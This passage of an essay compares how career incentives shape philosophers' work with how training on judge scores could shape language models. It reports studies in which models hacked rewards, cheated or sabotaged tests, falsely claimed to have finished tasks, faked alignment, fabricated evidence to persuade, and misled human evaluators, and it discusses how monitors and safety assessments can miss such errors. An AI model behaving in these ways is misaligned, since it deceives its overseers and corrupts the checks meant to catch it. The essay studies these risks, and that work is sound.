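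The low agreement between referees doesn't show how large their shared bias is. In the worked example, quality had a variance of 1 and shared bias a variance of 0.25. Swapping the two numbers leaves the variance of the referees' scores and their correlation of 0.31 unchanged, but choosing the best of 20 drafts then gains only 0.23 in quality and picks up 0.93 in shared bias. Afrin and Shihab prove that the two cases can't be distinguished from judges' scores alone, however many judges there are. Distinguishing them requires a separate measure of quality, and in philosophy the obvious source is more philosophers, who may well share the bias.

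Philosophers share some biases, so having several referees is less of a safeguard, but that doesn't make a fixed judge any safer. A judge trained on philosophers' ratings would learn those shared biases, and would add its own errors and those common to language models. Training several judges on the same ratings wouldn't remove the biases in those ratings. Since nearly all of LMCA's ratings come from one person, every judge trained on them could share even her idiosyncratic errors.

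## Do curiosity and reputation restrain philosophers, and does a trained model have anything like them?

A philosopher can know what referees like and still write something else. Many philosophers chose the field because they wanted to understand something, and most care what colleagues will think of their work in ten years. If these motives lead them to give up some approval to do better work, philosophy has drifted less than it would have if philosophers had sought only referees' approval. A trained model without such motives could drift further, even under the same judges.

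### What curiosity can prevent

In the earlier example of deleted qualifications, deleting an amount x gave an objection a quality of 2x − x² and a bonus of x from the judge. An author who cares only about the score chooses x = 1.5 and loses 0.25 in quality. If the author instead gives quality a weight of w and the score a weight of 1 − w, the best choice is

x = 1 + (1 − w)/2

and the loss in quality is ((1 − w)/2)². An author who weights the two equally loses 0.06, a quarter as much. Even moderate curiosity would therefore prevent most of the damage, provided the author can tell that the last few deletions made the objection worse. Someone taken in by their own confident prose gets no such protection.

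Curiosity probably does less to keep philosophers away from unimportant questions. A person can be curious about chmess, and Dennett's students may well have enjoyed their hot topics. Curiosity gives an author a reason to find out whether an argument works, but not to ask whether anyone else should care, and the critics mainly object to the questions philosophers choose.

### How rankings can replace curiosity

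Curiosity may also fade. In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) uses the term "value capture" for what happens when people with rich or half-formed values enter an institution that offers a simple version of them, usually a number. They let that version dominate their decisions without adapting it to themselves. He gives the example of two friends of a relative who skipped operas and dinners on a European holiday because they hadn't reached the daily step count on their Fitbits.

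People can use a number without being captured by it. A walker, for example, can check every few months whether counting steps has made them healthier, and stop if it hasn't. Nguyen also distinguishes capture from giving in to incentives. After *US News and World Report* began ranking American law schools, administrators had to chase a high rank or lose donors and applicants, whatever they privately valued. But the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder found that most prospective students came to care about the ranking itself. The same difference matters among philosophers. Someone who writes for referees only to get tenure can stop once she has it, but someone who has adopted the journals' ranking as her own standard has no reason to.

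Philosophers have rankings of this kind. In an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), Nguyen describes survey-based status rankings of journals and departments. He says new graduate students know nothing about them, but almost everyone leaves graduate school wondering about their highest-ranked publication. He had entered the field to think about the meaning of life and why things are beautiful, but he found that high-status journals mostly published small technical moves on arcane issues. Though he considers some of those moves very valuable, he became obsessed with climbing the ranking and "started writing philosophy that bored me". According to 99% Invisible's *The Score*, he nearly quit after ten years, then ignored the metrics and followed his curiosity.

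For years Nguyen let the rankings override his curiosity, until he grew bored and realized that something was wrong. He draws on the philosopher Elijah Millgram's idea that people test a goal by living with it, and that boredom is evidence that the goal doesn't suit them. Philosophers get this evidence every working day, and referees can't alter it. Still, this is one person's experience, and he did well after changing course. Interviews are unlikely to include philosophers who followed their curiosity and never found a job.

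Asking philosophers what motivates them wouldn't settle how common capture is. In what Nguyen calls application capture, an academic sincerely says they value truth and understanding, but judges an article's success by its citations and where it appeared. They then write more articles like the ones that did well by that standard.

### What experiments on rewards found

Psychologists have tested whether rewards make people less interested in a task. In a typical experiment, one group gets a reward for doing something interesting, such as solving puzzles, and another group does it without one. The rewards then stop, and the experimenter measures how much each group carries on by choice. Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan combined 128 experiments in *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (1999).

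They measured effects in standard deviations, so −0.40 means that the average rewarded person was 0.40 standard deviations below the average unrewarded one. These are the figures from the summary by Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001), in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*:

| Reward | Effect on what people chose to do | Effect on the interest they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Praise or other positive feedback | +0.33 | +0.31 |
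| Unexpected prize or payment | +0.01 | +0.05 |
| Prize or payment for working on the task | −0.40 | −0.15 |
| Prize or payment for finishing it | −0.44 | −0.17 |
| Prize or payment for doing it well | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| The same, when some people got less than the full reward | −0.88 | Not separated |

The −0.44 figure leaves out one outlying experiment, and the 1999 article gives −0.36. The last row is the closest to an academic career, because most papers sent to a selective journal bring their authors no reward. If the results are normally distributed, an effect of −0.88 means the average rewarded person falls below about 81% of the unrewarded group.

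However, that row comes from only six experiments, and their unrewarded groups weren't told how well they had done. In three other experiments, the unrewarded groups got equally bad news, and the difference was only −0.03. Hearing that they had done badly may therefore have discouraged people more than the reward did. A journal rejection gives philosophers bad news and also denies them a reward, so it could weaken their curiosity either way.

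The effect of praise also depends on how people give it. In five experiments, praise that informed people raised their interest by 0.66, while praise that pressured them lowered it by 0.44. A referee who says that the argument in section three is excellent is giving informative praise, while one who calls the paper promising and lists eleven changes required for acceptance may be closer to applying pressure.

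Researchers have disputed these findings for decades. In 1994, Cameron and Pierce concluded from a meta-analysis that rewards do little harm. Deci and colleagues objected that it mixed boring tasks with interesting ones and discarded about 20% of the effects as outliers, compared with 4% in their own meta-analysis. In a new analysis, Cameron and her colleagues again concluded that rewards are not harmful in general, and that they increase interest in dull tasks. *Do Immediate External Rewards Really Enhance Intrinsic Motivation?* describes experiments by Woolley and her colleagues in which a bonus right after a task made people more interested in it than a delayed bonus or no bonus did. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* cites a review of 65 data sets from people with intellectual and developmental disabilities, where the average effect was indistinguishable from zero.

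Most of these qualifications give little reason to think journals leave curiosity intact, since philosophy is not supposed to be dull and a journal's rewards are far from immediate. The bigger difficulty in applying these experiments to philosophers is that they measure whether people return to a task after the rewards have ended, whereas a philosopher's rewards continue for decades. The effects are also smaller for college students than for children, and philosophers are older still and chose their field knowing how badly it pays. The experiments make it plausible that journals weaken philosophers' curiosity, but they can't show by how much.

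### When people who want credit do better

Some philosophers of science think a research community can do well even if its members mostly want credit. Kitcher's *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) begins with the theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. Almost every chemist in Europe favoured it in the 1770s, but it had died out by 1804. Because a field's favourite theory may be wrong, the field benefits if some people work on the alternative, but they may have to work on the theory that looks worse.

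A simplified version of his model shows how ambition can help. Suppose ten researchers want to solve a problem and exactly one of two methods can work. Method A is the right one with probability 0.7 and method B with probability 0.3. If n people use the right method, at least one of them succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5ⁿ. With n people on A and the rest on B, the chance that somebody solves the problem is

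0.7(1 − 0.5ⁿ) + 0.3(1 − 0.5¹⁰⁻ⁿ)

All ten choose A if they each pick the method that is more likely to be right. But if they want credit, and everyone who uses the successful method is equally likely to get it, they also consider how many others will choose the same method.

| What the researchers do | On method A | On method B | Chance that somebody succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All choose the likelier method | 10 | 0 | 69.9% |
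| All choose their best chance of credit | 7 | 3 | 95.7% |
| They divide in the best possible way | 6 | 4 | 97.0% |

With seven people on A and three on B, each person on A has a 9.9% chance of getting the credit and each person on B has an 8.8% chance. Nobody gains by switching, because someone who moved from B to A would have an 8.7% chance and someone who moved from A to B would have a 7.0% chance. The researchers come close to the best division by seeking credit, even though none of them is trying to achieve it.

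The truth-seekers do badly in this example partly because each wants to be on the right side personally. If they wanted the answer found, no matter who found it, one of the ten would see that moving to B raises the group's chance from 69.9% to 84.9%, and others would follow. Seeking credit therefore works better than seeking truth here only if the truth-seekers are rather self-centred.

The credit must also go to people who solve the problem. In science, the priority rule gives all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, however close the others were. Strevens argued in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) that this rule distributes researchers among projects in the way that most benefits society. Philosophers seldom agree that anyone has solved a problem, so they mostly get credit for publishing papers that other people discuss. A philosopher who moves to a topic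 nobody else works on escapes her rivals, but she also loses the people who would have refereed and cited her work. Ambition can therefore lead everyone to the same topic, as in Dennett's story of the student with the hot topic.

Even in science, the case for credit is mixed. In a 2016 talk, *The Credit Economy and the Economic Rationality of Science*, Kevin Zollman modelled researchers' choices and found that wanting credit may make scientists work harder but may also send too many of them to the wrong research programmes. In the journal article that followed in 2018, he concluded that in many situations, though not all, the most rational scientists want both truth and credit. A philosopher who is both curious and ambitious is therefore not necessarily compromised, and may do better work than someone with only one of those motives.

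Caring about truth doesn't guarantee honesty either. Bright's *On Fraud* shows that when fraud has a downside, people who want only credit will sometimes report exactly what they found, while people who care about the truth have reason to report something else. For example, a researcher who feels certain of a theory might get a result against it and fear that publishing the result will mislead others. A philosopher convinced of a conclusion could leave out a known weakness in the argument for the same reason.

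### What reputation punishes

Referees judge papers one at a time, but colleagues remember who wrote them. If a philosopher is known for misdescribing opponents, colleagues will read her next paper with suspicion. Philosophers therefore have a reason to avoid mistakes that two referees would miss but a later reader would catch.

The punishment often comes late, though. Suppose readers have a 5% chance each year of exposing a flaw. The chance that somebody has exposed it is 79% after thirty years, but only 26% after six, when a tenure committee might meet. An author who badly needs the job can reasonably take the risk. *The Scientific Ponzi Scheme* models a scientist who games a system of social penalties for overturned work, and argues that such penalties may not be enough without other safeguards.

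Reputation is an imperfect proxy for the quality of a philosopher's work, because it depends on who hears about the work and whom they believe. Rubin and Schneider (2020) argue in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* that the way news spreads through a scientific community affects who gets credit for a discovery, so the priority rule can disadvantage some researchers. A famous name may also help a mistaken argument survive, because readers assume they must have misunderstood it.

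The pursuit of reputation can lower quality when researchers race to publish first. Scientific American notes that the priority rule has drawbacks such as secrecy and sloppy work, and structural biology provides unusually direct evidence. Biologists who work out the shape of a protein deposit it in a public database that includes objective measures of each structure's quality. In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found that researchers competed most over the most promising structures, finished them faster and did them worse. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first. Philosophers rarely race to the same result, but if a dozen of them notice the same overstatement by an eminent colleague, each has a reason to submit a reply quickly.

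Uygun Tunc and Pritchard, in *Can economic approaches to science do away with epistemic virtue?*, doubt that the desire for credit could keep science honest by itself. They imagine a scientist whose choice of methods doesn't depend on credit, one who cares about both truth and credit, and one who cares only about credit. In a field with reliable standards, the two who care about truth do much the same work. When standards are weak and jobs are scarce, the one who cares about both uses whatever methods are publishable, and the one who cares only about credit cuts corners or commits fraud if the risk is low. They point out that many published psychology findings failed when other researchers repeated the experiments, even though the original scientists had been competing for credit.

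Their argument also applies to the people who give approval. Uygun Tunc and Pritchard note that careful peer review filters out flawed work, but that doing it well is rarely in the reviewer's own interest. A philosophy referee who spends two days checking an argument usually gets no public credit. Referee approval would therefore be less informative if all referees cared only about approval. The quality of a judge model trained on philosophers' ratings is likewise limited by how carefully the raters worked.

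### What a model gets from human text

A language model starts reinforcement learning with many of the habits of curious people, because developers first train it to predict an enormous amount of human writing. That writing includes philosophers raising objections to their own views, admitting doubts and abandoning arguments that don't work, and the model can do the same when someone asks it to think about free will. It is much harder to say whether the model wants to understand anything, but a habit of looking for its own mistakes would improve its work either way.

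Later training may remove the habit, however. Wei Dai, an independent researcher who has long written about AI and philosophy, worries that a model could learn to do good philosophy from human text and then lose this when developers train it on human feedback, which favours arguments that look good to the user. He also thinks people often fail to recognise good philosophy, so they might not notice the loss. One reply to Dai was that an AI capable of groundbreaking science would realise that its philosophy was poor, try to improve it, and avoid irreversible decisions in the meantime. But that assumes the AI would care about getting philosophy right, and Dai fears training might remove that disposition.

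Developers can slow such changes with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. With the usual KL penalty, the policy that does best gives each output a probability proportional to

π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

where π₀ is the starting model, r is the judge's score, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model mentions the weakest point of its own argument in 80% of its objections, and the judge marks these objections down by one point but is otherwise indifferent. With β = 1, the share falls to 60%. With β = 0.25, it falls to 7%.

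The penalty resembles a philosopher's attachment to how she was taught to write more than it resembles curiosity. It protects every habit of the starting model equally, including bad ones. If the starting model flatters readers, the penalty slows any training that would make it stop. A curious author can make large changes that improve the work and refuse small ones that make it worse. The penalty doesn't differ according to whether a change improves the work, because the formula's only term for quality is the judge's score.

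Developers also train models to have a certain character. They might describe someone who is honest, open-minded and curious, and reward answers that fit the description. This could help a lot if the model becomes more likely to check its arguments when nobody has asked it to. But someone still has to judge whether an answer fits, and an answer can sound curious even if the model hasn't investigated anything. A model might learn to begin every objection with "What puzzles me here is", in which case the judge's score for curiosity would be one more proxy.

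### Knowing how and being inclined to

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith separates the capability to do philosophy in a way that people would endorse on reflection from the disposition to do it that way. He expects sufficiently advanced AI to get the capability by default, though perhaps later than people would like. He worries more about disposition, because an AI could know exactly how a thoughtful person would extend the idea of manipulation to a strange new case and still do something else.

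People with no interest in philosophy rarely spend ten years getting good at it, so a philosopher's skill is some evidence of curiosity, though Nguyen's decade of boring papers shows that it isn't conclusive. A model's skill is much weaker evidence, because training to predict text gives it skills in philosophy, tax law and romantic fiction regardless of its inclinations.

Carlsmith gives two reasons why the disposition might be harder to produce in philosophy than in other conceptual research. First, no event ever shows that an ethical argument was right, whereas a forecaster can practise on predictions that come true or false next month. Second, there may be no single correct way to do ethics that every intelligent being would discover, in which case an AI would have to learn the way people do it. He recommends training on examples of people reasoning well about unfamiliar cases in practice,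 rather than on the broad theoretical arguments of most academic papers. He is optimistic about making progress, and he thinks an AI doesn't need sophisticated philosophy to recognise that the worst things it could do, such as killing people or copying itself out of its developer's control, are wrong.

### Rewards that depend only on the output

How a model is rewarded could explain why it would lack the right disposition. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how brain-like AI might go wrong, points out that nearly all rewards in AI training depend only on what the model visibly does. But he thinks the drives behind people's friendships, morality and self-image depend partly on what they are thinking, so a person can feel bad about a lie that nobody will ever discover.

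AI researchers have already built curiosity into programs by rewarding them for coming across things that were new to them, which eventually helped programs win the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. To reward surprise, the training software needs access to the program's predictions, which its moves alone don't reveal. A judge that reads a finished objection to utilitarianism has no such access to the model that wrote it, so it gives the same score whether the model found the flaw by looking for one or wrote down what objections usually contain.

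Byrnes's main argument is that penalising lying in practice penalises only the lies that somebody catches, so training consistently favours lying that nobody catches. Likewise, training a policy to do philosophy penalises only the bad arguments that the judge recognises. A philosopher who privately notices a gap in her proof may be embarrassed by it even if the referees were delighted, but a policy gets the same reward with or without a gap that the judge misses.

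Some readers of Byrnes objected that a reward based on internal signals would have the same problem, because a policy could learn to produce the signals of sincerity without being sincere. He partly agrees. He also thinks a curiosity drive would make AI harder to control, so he doesn't recommend it as a cure. It might not cure drift either, since a policy rewarded for novelty could earn that reward by exploring chmess.

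He aims the argument mostly at future systems that get their abilities from reinforcement learning. Today's models get most of theirs from human text, and he thinks training on human feedback has so far been too weak to turn them into schemers. A model trained heavily on a philosophy judge's scores would fall between these two cases, and the more of its skill came from those scores, the more the argument would apply.

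### Can learning to cheat change a model's character?

A model trained with rewards for fooling its judge might learn more than the tricks themselves. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training where cheating worked. One trick was to end the program early so that the tests appeared to pass.

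At about the same time as the model learned to cheat, it began to behave badly in situations unrelated to passing tests. It reasoned about harmful goals, pretended to share its developers' aims, and cooperated with people who had malicious plans. When the researchers asked it to write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training on conversations made it behave well in conversations, but not in longer tasks it did by itself.

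The spread shrank when researchers prevented the cheating, made the safety training more varied, or told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated after being told this, but its other bad behaviour fell by 75 to 90%. A plausible explanation is that a model trained on permitted cheating doesn't learn to see itself as a rule-breaker.

People may have a mild version of this. A philosopher who pads one paper with flattering citations may find the next dishonesty easier, or may see the padding as normal practice and stay honest about everything else. Nobody has shown that flattering a philosophy judge spreads to other behavior the way cheating on code does. Bypassing a test is an obvious violation, but stating an objection slightly too confidently is a matter of degree, and a model might not learn anything about itself from doing it. If the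 flattery did spread, training would have weakened the habits from human text that were supposed to take the place of curiosity.

### An output has no reputation

When a judge gives a policy's objection a low score, training makes similar objections less likely, but there are no later consequences. If one objection contains a fabricated quotation, the judge doesn't check the next one more closely, and nobody returns in five years to take back the reward for an argument that turned out to be wrong. Companies do care about their models' reputations, which affects how they train the next model but not the reward for any particular output.

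This removes some of reputation's harm as well as its benefits. A judge that sees only the text can't favour a famous author, as the journals in Peters and Ceci's experiment may have done.

Developers could build a kind of reputation into training by checking some outputs more thoroughly and subtracting reward for the errors they find. The penalty would have to be large if the checks caught few errors. Suppose exaggeration adds 0.2 to an objection's score, and the check exposes one exaggerated objection in twenty. Exaggerating still raises the average score unless the penalty for each exposed objection is more than 0.2/0.05, or 4 points, on a scale where a perfect objection gets 1. Penalties of that size could make a model's outputs too cautious, as when Eisenstein and colleagues rewarded summaries for factual accuracy and got shorter ones without numbers. For philosophers, the penalty can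 be large without anyone setting it, because a scandal affects how people see everything a philosopher has written.

Tong and colleagues' policy earned its rewards from a judge that was trained on citations and predicts them from a paper's text at the moment of writing. Real citations may look like a substitute for reputation because they reflect what many researchers thought of a paper over several years, but the judge makes its prediction before other researchers respond. If a real paper has a fatal flaw, its author may suffer when someone finds it, while the policy keeps its predicted citations.

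Even real citation counts aren't reliably lower for flawed work. Uygun Tunc and Pritchard point to studies in which citations failed to distinguish findings that held up in later experiments from findings that didn't, or even retracted articles from unretracted ones. The problem could be worse in philosophy, because a mistake that people are eager to correct can attract more replies than a careful argument. A policy trained on philosophers' citations might learn to make claims that are wrong in ways philosophers think worth correcting.

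Citations are also hard to predict from a paper's idea alone. TastyBench, a small test of models' research judgment, used 38 papers from early 2024 on improving language models' reasoning with reinforcement learning. It ranked the papers by how quickly they gathered citations, reduced each abstract to its central idea without the results, and had models choose between the ideas two at a time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did about equally badly, even when told that only citations mattered. Gemini's ranking had a correlation of 0.525 with the citation ranking when it could read each paper's full introduction and methods, but those sections often discuss the results.

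Training can improve such predictions, as it did for Tong and colleagues' judge, but that judge was trained on hundreds of thousands of examples. Philosophy has far fewer papers than the sciences, and many receive only a handful of citations over decades, so a judge trained on them would have much less to learn from.

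## What mistakes would each process produce, and who would notice them?

A paper about chmess can contain no errors and still prove something nobody needed proved. Dennett and Kitcher mostly complain about papers of this kind. A policy trained on judges' approval is more likely to fail by writing about questions that matter and making mistakes its judges don't see.

The difference comes mainly from who chooses the question. Philosophers choose their own topics, and referees can check reasoning more easily than importance, so career incentives mostly distort the choice of topic. In a training run like the ones described earlier, the developer supplies the positions, so the policy can't switch to an easier topic and its errors have to be in the arguments. A policy that also chose its own questions could make both kinds of error.

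Outsiders can often notice when a topic has drifted away from anything important. A biologist who can't follow a paper's logic can still ask what would change if its conclusion were true. That question won't catch a persuasive error on an important topic, because a lot would change if the conclusion were true, so someone has to find the flaw in the argument.

Training can make bad arguments harder to spot even as it makes sound ones more common. Suppose that on some hard question, 10% of a policy's arguments are sound, 30% have a subtle flaw that the judge misses, and 60% have an obvious flaw. Suppose also that training removes everything the judge rejects and leaves the rest in the same proportions. The share of sound arguments rises to 25%, but a reader as good as the judge, who could once spot two thirds of the bad arguments, now can't spot any. The danger is greatest where good arguments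 are rare to begin with. On an easier question, where 75% of the arguments were sound at the start and 5% had a subtle flaw, only about 6% of the approved arguments would be bad.

### A safety argument that depends on one phrase

Suppose a company wants to know whether it can trust a new model to work unsupervised. An AI research assistant, trained on judges' ratings, writes this argument:

1. A model is trustworthy if it almost never deceives people when it has an opportunity to deceive them.
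2. The safety test gave the model 10,000 opportunities to deceive people, and it stayed honest every time.
3. So the model is trustworthy.

The assistant adds that with no failures in 10,000 trials, the true failure rate is below 0.03% with 95% confidence. This holds as long as the trials are a fair sample of the situations that matter.

The argument equivocates on "opportunity to deceive". *Truth or Sophistry?* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models resist fallacies, defines equivocation as using an ambiguous word or phrase in more than one sense within the same argument. The first premise is plausible only if the phrase means a situation where deception would work. In the second premise, it means a scene that the test's designers wrote to look like such a situation. If the model recognised the test, it never had a real opportunity to deceive. So if the phrase has the first meaning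 throughout, nobody knows whether the second premise is true, and if it has the second meaning throughout, the first premise is false, because a model could behave well in staged scenes and badly everywhere else.

A judge could easily like this argument because it is short and clear, answers the question, and includes a large sample and a correct statistic. A more careful draft would conclude only that the model is honest in situations like the test, and would leave the company to decide how similar its real uses are. If the judge prefers firm answers, the careful draft scores lower. Training could then favour the equivocation without any intent to mislead, just as it favoured deleting qualifications in the earlier example.

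Many philosophers would catch an equivocation in an argument of three numbered lines. They would find it harder to catch in a hundred-page report that uses one meaning of a word in chapter two and another in chapter nine. A judge model may not help much either. In *Beyond Logical Forms* (2026), a test of fallacy classification, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini identified none of the equivocations, though it is a small model and much stronger ones now exist.

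### Why automated research might hide its errors better

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, think errors like this could lead people to release a dangerous model. They consider a plan in which AI agents gradually take over the research into whether the next generation of AI is safe. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model isn't scheming, or pursuing a hidden goal. They assume that the agents doing the research aren't scheming, so none of them is sabotaging the work.

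The plan still has a problem because researchers can't test an advanced AI in situations where it could do serious harm. They have to use stand-ins, such as honesty tests, and then judge how far the results apply to real use. Human researchers make mistakes in these judgments too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why the mistakes would be harder to find in automated research. These reasons apply to philosophy to different degrees.

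**Optimisation pressure** applies to philosophy as well as alignment, because it requires only that judges miss some flaws and that training rewards whatever they approve. It also has the most experimental support of the five.

**Unfamiliar mistakes** are ones that a human researcher wouldn't make and a human reviewer might not look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. In the argument about trustworthiness, that mistake could mean that none of the 10,000 opportunities was real. It is less clear what an unfamiliar mistake in a philosophical argument would look like, and the idea that AI would make such mistakes in philosophy is still mostly conjecture. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) found language models making some of the systematic errors that a theory of human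 reasoning predicts, and equivocation is also a familiar human mistake.

There is better evidence that models' outputs are correlated. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also finds that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Both results come from test questions rather than essays, but copies of one policy would presumably repeat the same philosophical mistake. Philosophers, by contrast, can often publish a paper by pointing out a colleague's mistake.

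Correlated errors do the most damage when somebody has to combine many results into one number. Suppose a company starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that its new model is scheming. It then gets ten reassuring papers, each reporting a test that a scheming model would have had a 50% chance of passing. If the papers are independent, the probability of scheming falls to 0.02%. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten rest on the same false assumption, in which case a scheming model would pass every test, the probability is 2.5%, about a hundred times higher. Philosophers rarely have to combine results this way, so the problem is worse for safety assessments than for philosophy.

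**Volume** matters when papers can be written faster than reviewers can read them. Bowkis and colleagues expect that reviewers will feel pressure to hurry when faced with a large amount of AI research. Philosophy is already short of reviewers, since the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* sends about five invitations for every two that referees accept. An unread philosophy paper usually does no harm, but a company with a launch date might rely on an assessment based on papers that nobody has read closely.

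**Arguments that people can't evaluate** are hypothetical in both fields. Bowkis and colleagues are thinking of AI far more capable than people, which might reason with concepts people don't have. Philosophers can refuse to accept an argument that none of them can follow, but a judge model might give it a high score.

Bowkis and colleagues also cite failures of current models. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished in 29% of samples. These figures are good evidence that models produce bad work when they can't produce good work, but weak evidence about undetected errors, because researchers detected all of these failures. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are easy to catch now, but expect this to change as the tasks get harder to check.

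### Revising a definition fifty times

Philosophers often test a definition by looking for counterexamples and then repairing it. Drucker and Mahowald (2026), in *The Counterexample Game*, had language models do the same with 20 ordinary concepts. One starting definition was "A game is an activity done for fun." A model objected that a stressed professional poker player is playing a game without having fun, and all five human raters accepted the objection. Another model instance then revised the definition, and the process repeated.

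In the longest runs, three models from different companies took turns for 50 rounds, and the average definition grew from 11 words to 95. The judge, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the definitions slightly more accurate after the first two rounds and no better after that. The share of counterexamples it considered valid fell from 48% to 9%. Once the obvious problems were gone, the models kept inventing doubtful counterexamples, and the repairs often just added to a list of exceptions.

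Opus also accepted many more counterexamples than people did. Drucker, Mahowald and three philosophy graduate students rated 60 counterexamples from Opus's games against itself. They accepted 32% on average, while Opus accepted 60%. For example, four of the five people denied that children's make-believe with no fixed rules was a game, while Opus accepted that it was, appealing to developmental psychologists and game theorists. More than half of the individual human verdicts on the counterexamples Opus accepted were rejections.

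Nobody trained a model on Opus's verdicts, so this was not reward hacking. A policy trained on them could earn full reward for many counterexamples that philosophers reject. A generous judge does little harm if it ranks the outputs well, though, and Opus did better at ranking. It agreed with individual raters 57 to 72% of the time, compared with 57 to 78% among the raters themselves. The accuracy ratings are less reliable because they came from Opus alone. Some of the models in the long runs were also well behind the best available, and current models may be better at the game.

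### When a model learns to win the argument

The nearest thing to an experiment in training on philosophical approval comes from Google DeepMind. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) took 156 moral dilemmas from classic novels such as *Les Misérables* and had a small model argue about each one from five ethical theories, including utilitarianism. The model wrote eight arguments at a time and judged every pair itself, and the winners earned more reward. Because the model being trained was also the judge, the judge changed during training, and the reward used no philosopher's ratings. Before training, the model had chosen the argument that people preferred in 78.5% of the human-written pairs on which it gave a consistent verdict.

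After training, the model sounded more decisive, using "must" and "should" more often and "because" less often. It also became more consistent. On a separate set of ambiguous moral choices, changing the order of the options reversed 14.3% of its verdicts before training and 6.6% afterwards. But its moral judgment did not improve. Its accuracy at picking the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%, and it accepted the user's framing somewhat more often when asked for personal advice. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict learns to use the easiest premise to find, which is the one in the prompt. They trained only one small model, and no person rated its new arguments. Still, someone who checked only whether its verdicts were stable would have thought training had made it better at ethics.

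We have much more evidence about persuading people on political questions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models talk to 76,977 British adults about 707 issues. They checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims and rated 81% as accurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The most persuasive instruction was to use facts and evidence. With that instruction, 62% of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

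Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, open-weight models wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This moved people's opinions by a further 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Choosing the best of 12 replies is a very mild form of optimisation, at most 1.57 nats per reply. For the most persuasive combination of methods, they estimated that a model would make 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0%. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

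Models that made more claims tended to be more persuasive and to get more of those claims wrong, but the false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told a model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was not significantly more persuasive. The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy also isn't universal, since training models to imitate persuasive conversations raised their accuracy by 4.9 points without making them noticeably more persuasive. Changing a stranger's opinion about immigration is also different from getting a philosopher to rate an argument highly. But a philosophy judge that gave higher ratings to arguments with many considerations could have a similar effect, producing more considerations of lower average quality.

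A crowd's sense of who argued well can also differ from a formal standard. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports 192 debates involving 13 students and nine set-ups of older language models. Crowdworkers ranked all nine set-ups above every student. The models did much worse under formal rules that decided the winner by who conceded or withdrew a claim. These rules are also a doubtful measure of quality, since a debater who honestly gives up a bad claim loses.

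In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained models directly on persuasion. A small model played the prosecutor in historical London trials, working from a fixed list of evidence, and earned reward by convincing a larger model that played the juror. When the juror was hard to convince, the number of claims the prosecutor made up rose from about one per trial to more than six after 100 training steps. Appeals to logic were also associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, but the reward did not distinguish them from fabrications.

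One of their results complicates Bowkis and colleagues' case. Fabrications from later in training were easier to recognise. A policy only has to get past its own judge, and a careless judge will let crude errors through. Optimisation pressure therefore produces mistakes that one judge misses, but they may be obvious to a more careful reader. The worrying case is a judge about as good as the best readers available, because then nobody is left to catch what it missed.

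### The dispute over whether training teaches models to mislead

Researchers often cite an experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) as evidence that ordinary training can produce models that fool people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, the team used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. For the stories, they used two reward models, one based on people's judgments of similar answers and one based on general preferences between chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded passing two simple tests, because their evaluators mostly relied on simple tests. People then had three minutes to judge an answer about a story, or ten to judge a program.

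| Task | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs people accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward from similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward from general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' answers hardly became more correct. On the stories, the trained models defended wrong answers with convincing invented evidence and subtly flawed causal reasoning. These seem like errors a philosophy judge might miss.

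Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that bugs could explain much of the result. The software had cut the stories so short that in about 86 to 88% of cases the policy didn't have enough information to find the right answer, so it had little chance of learning to find it. The reward model wasn't given the story at all, so it couldn't score answers on whether they were correct.

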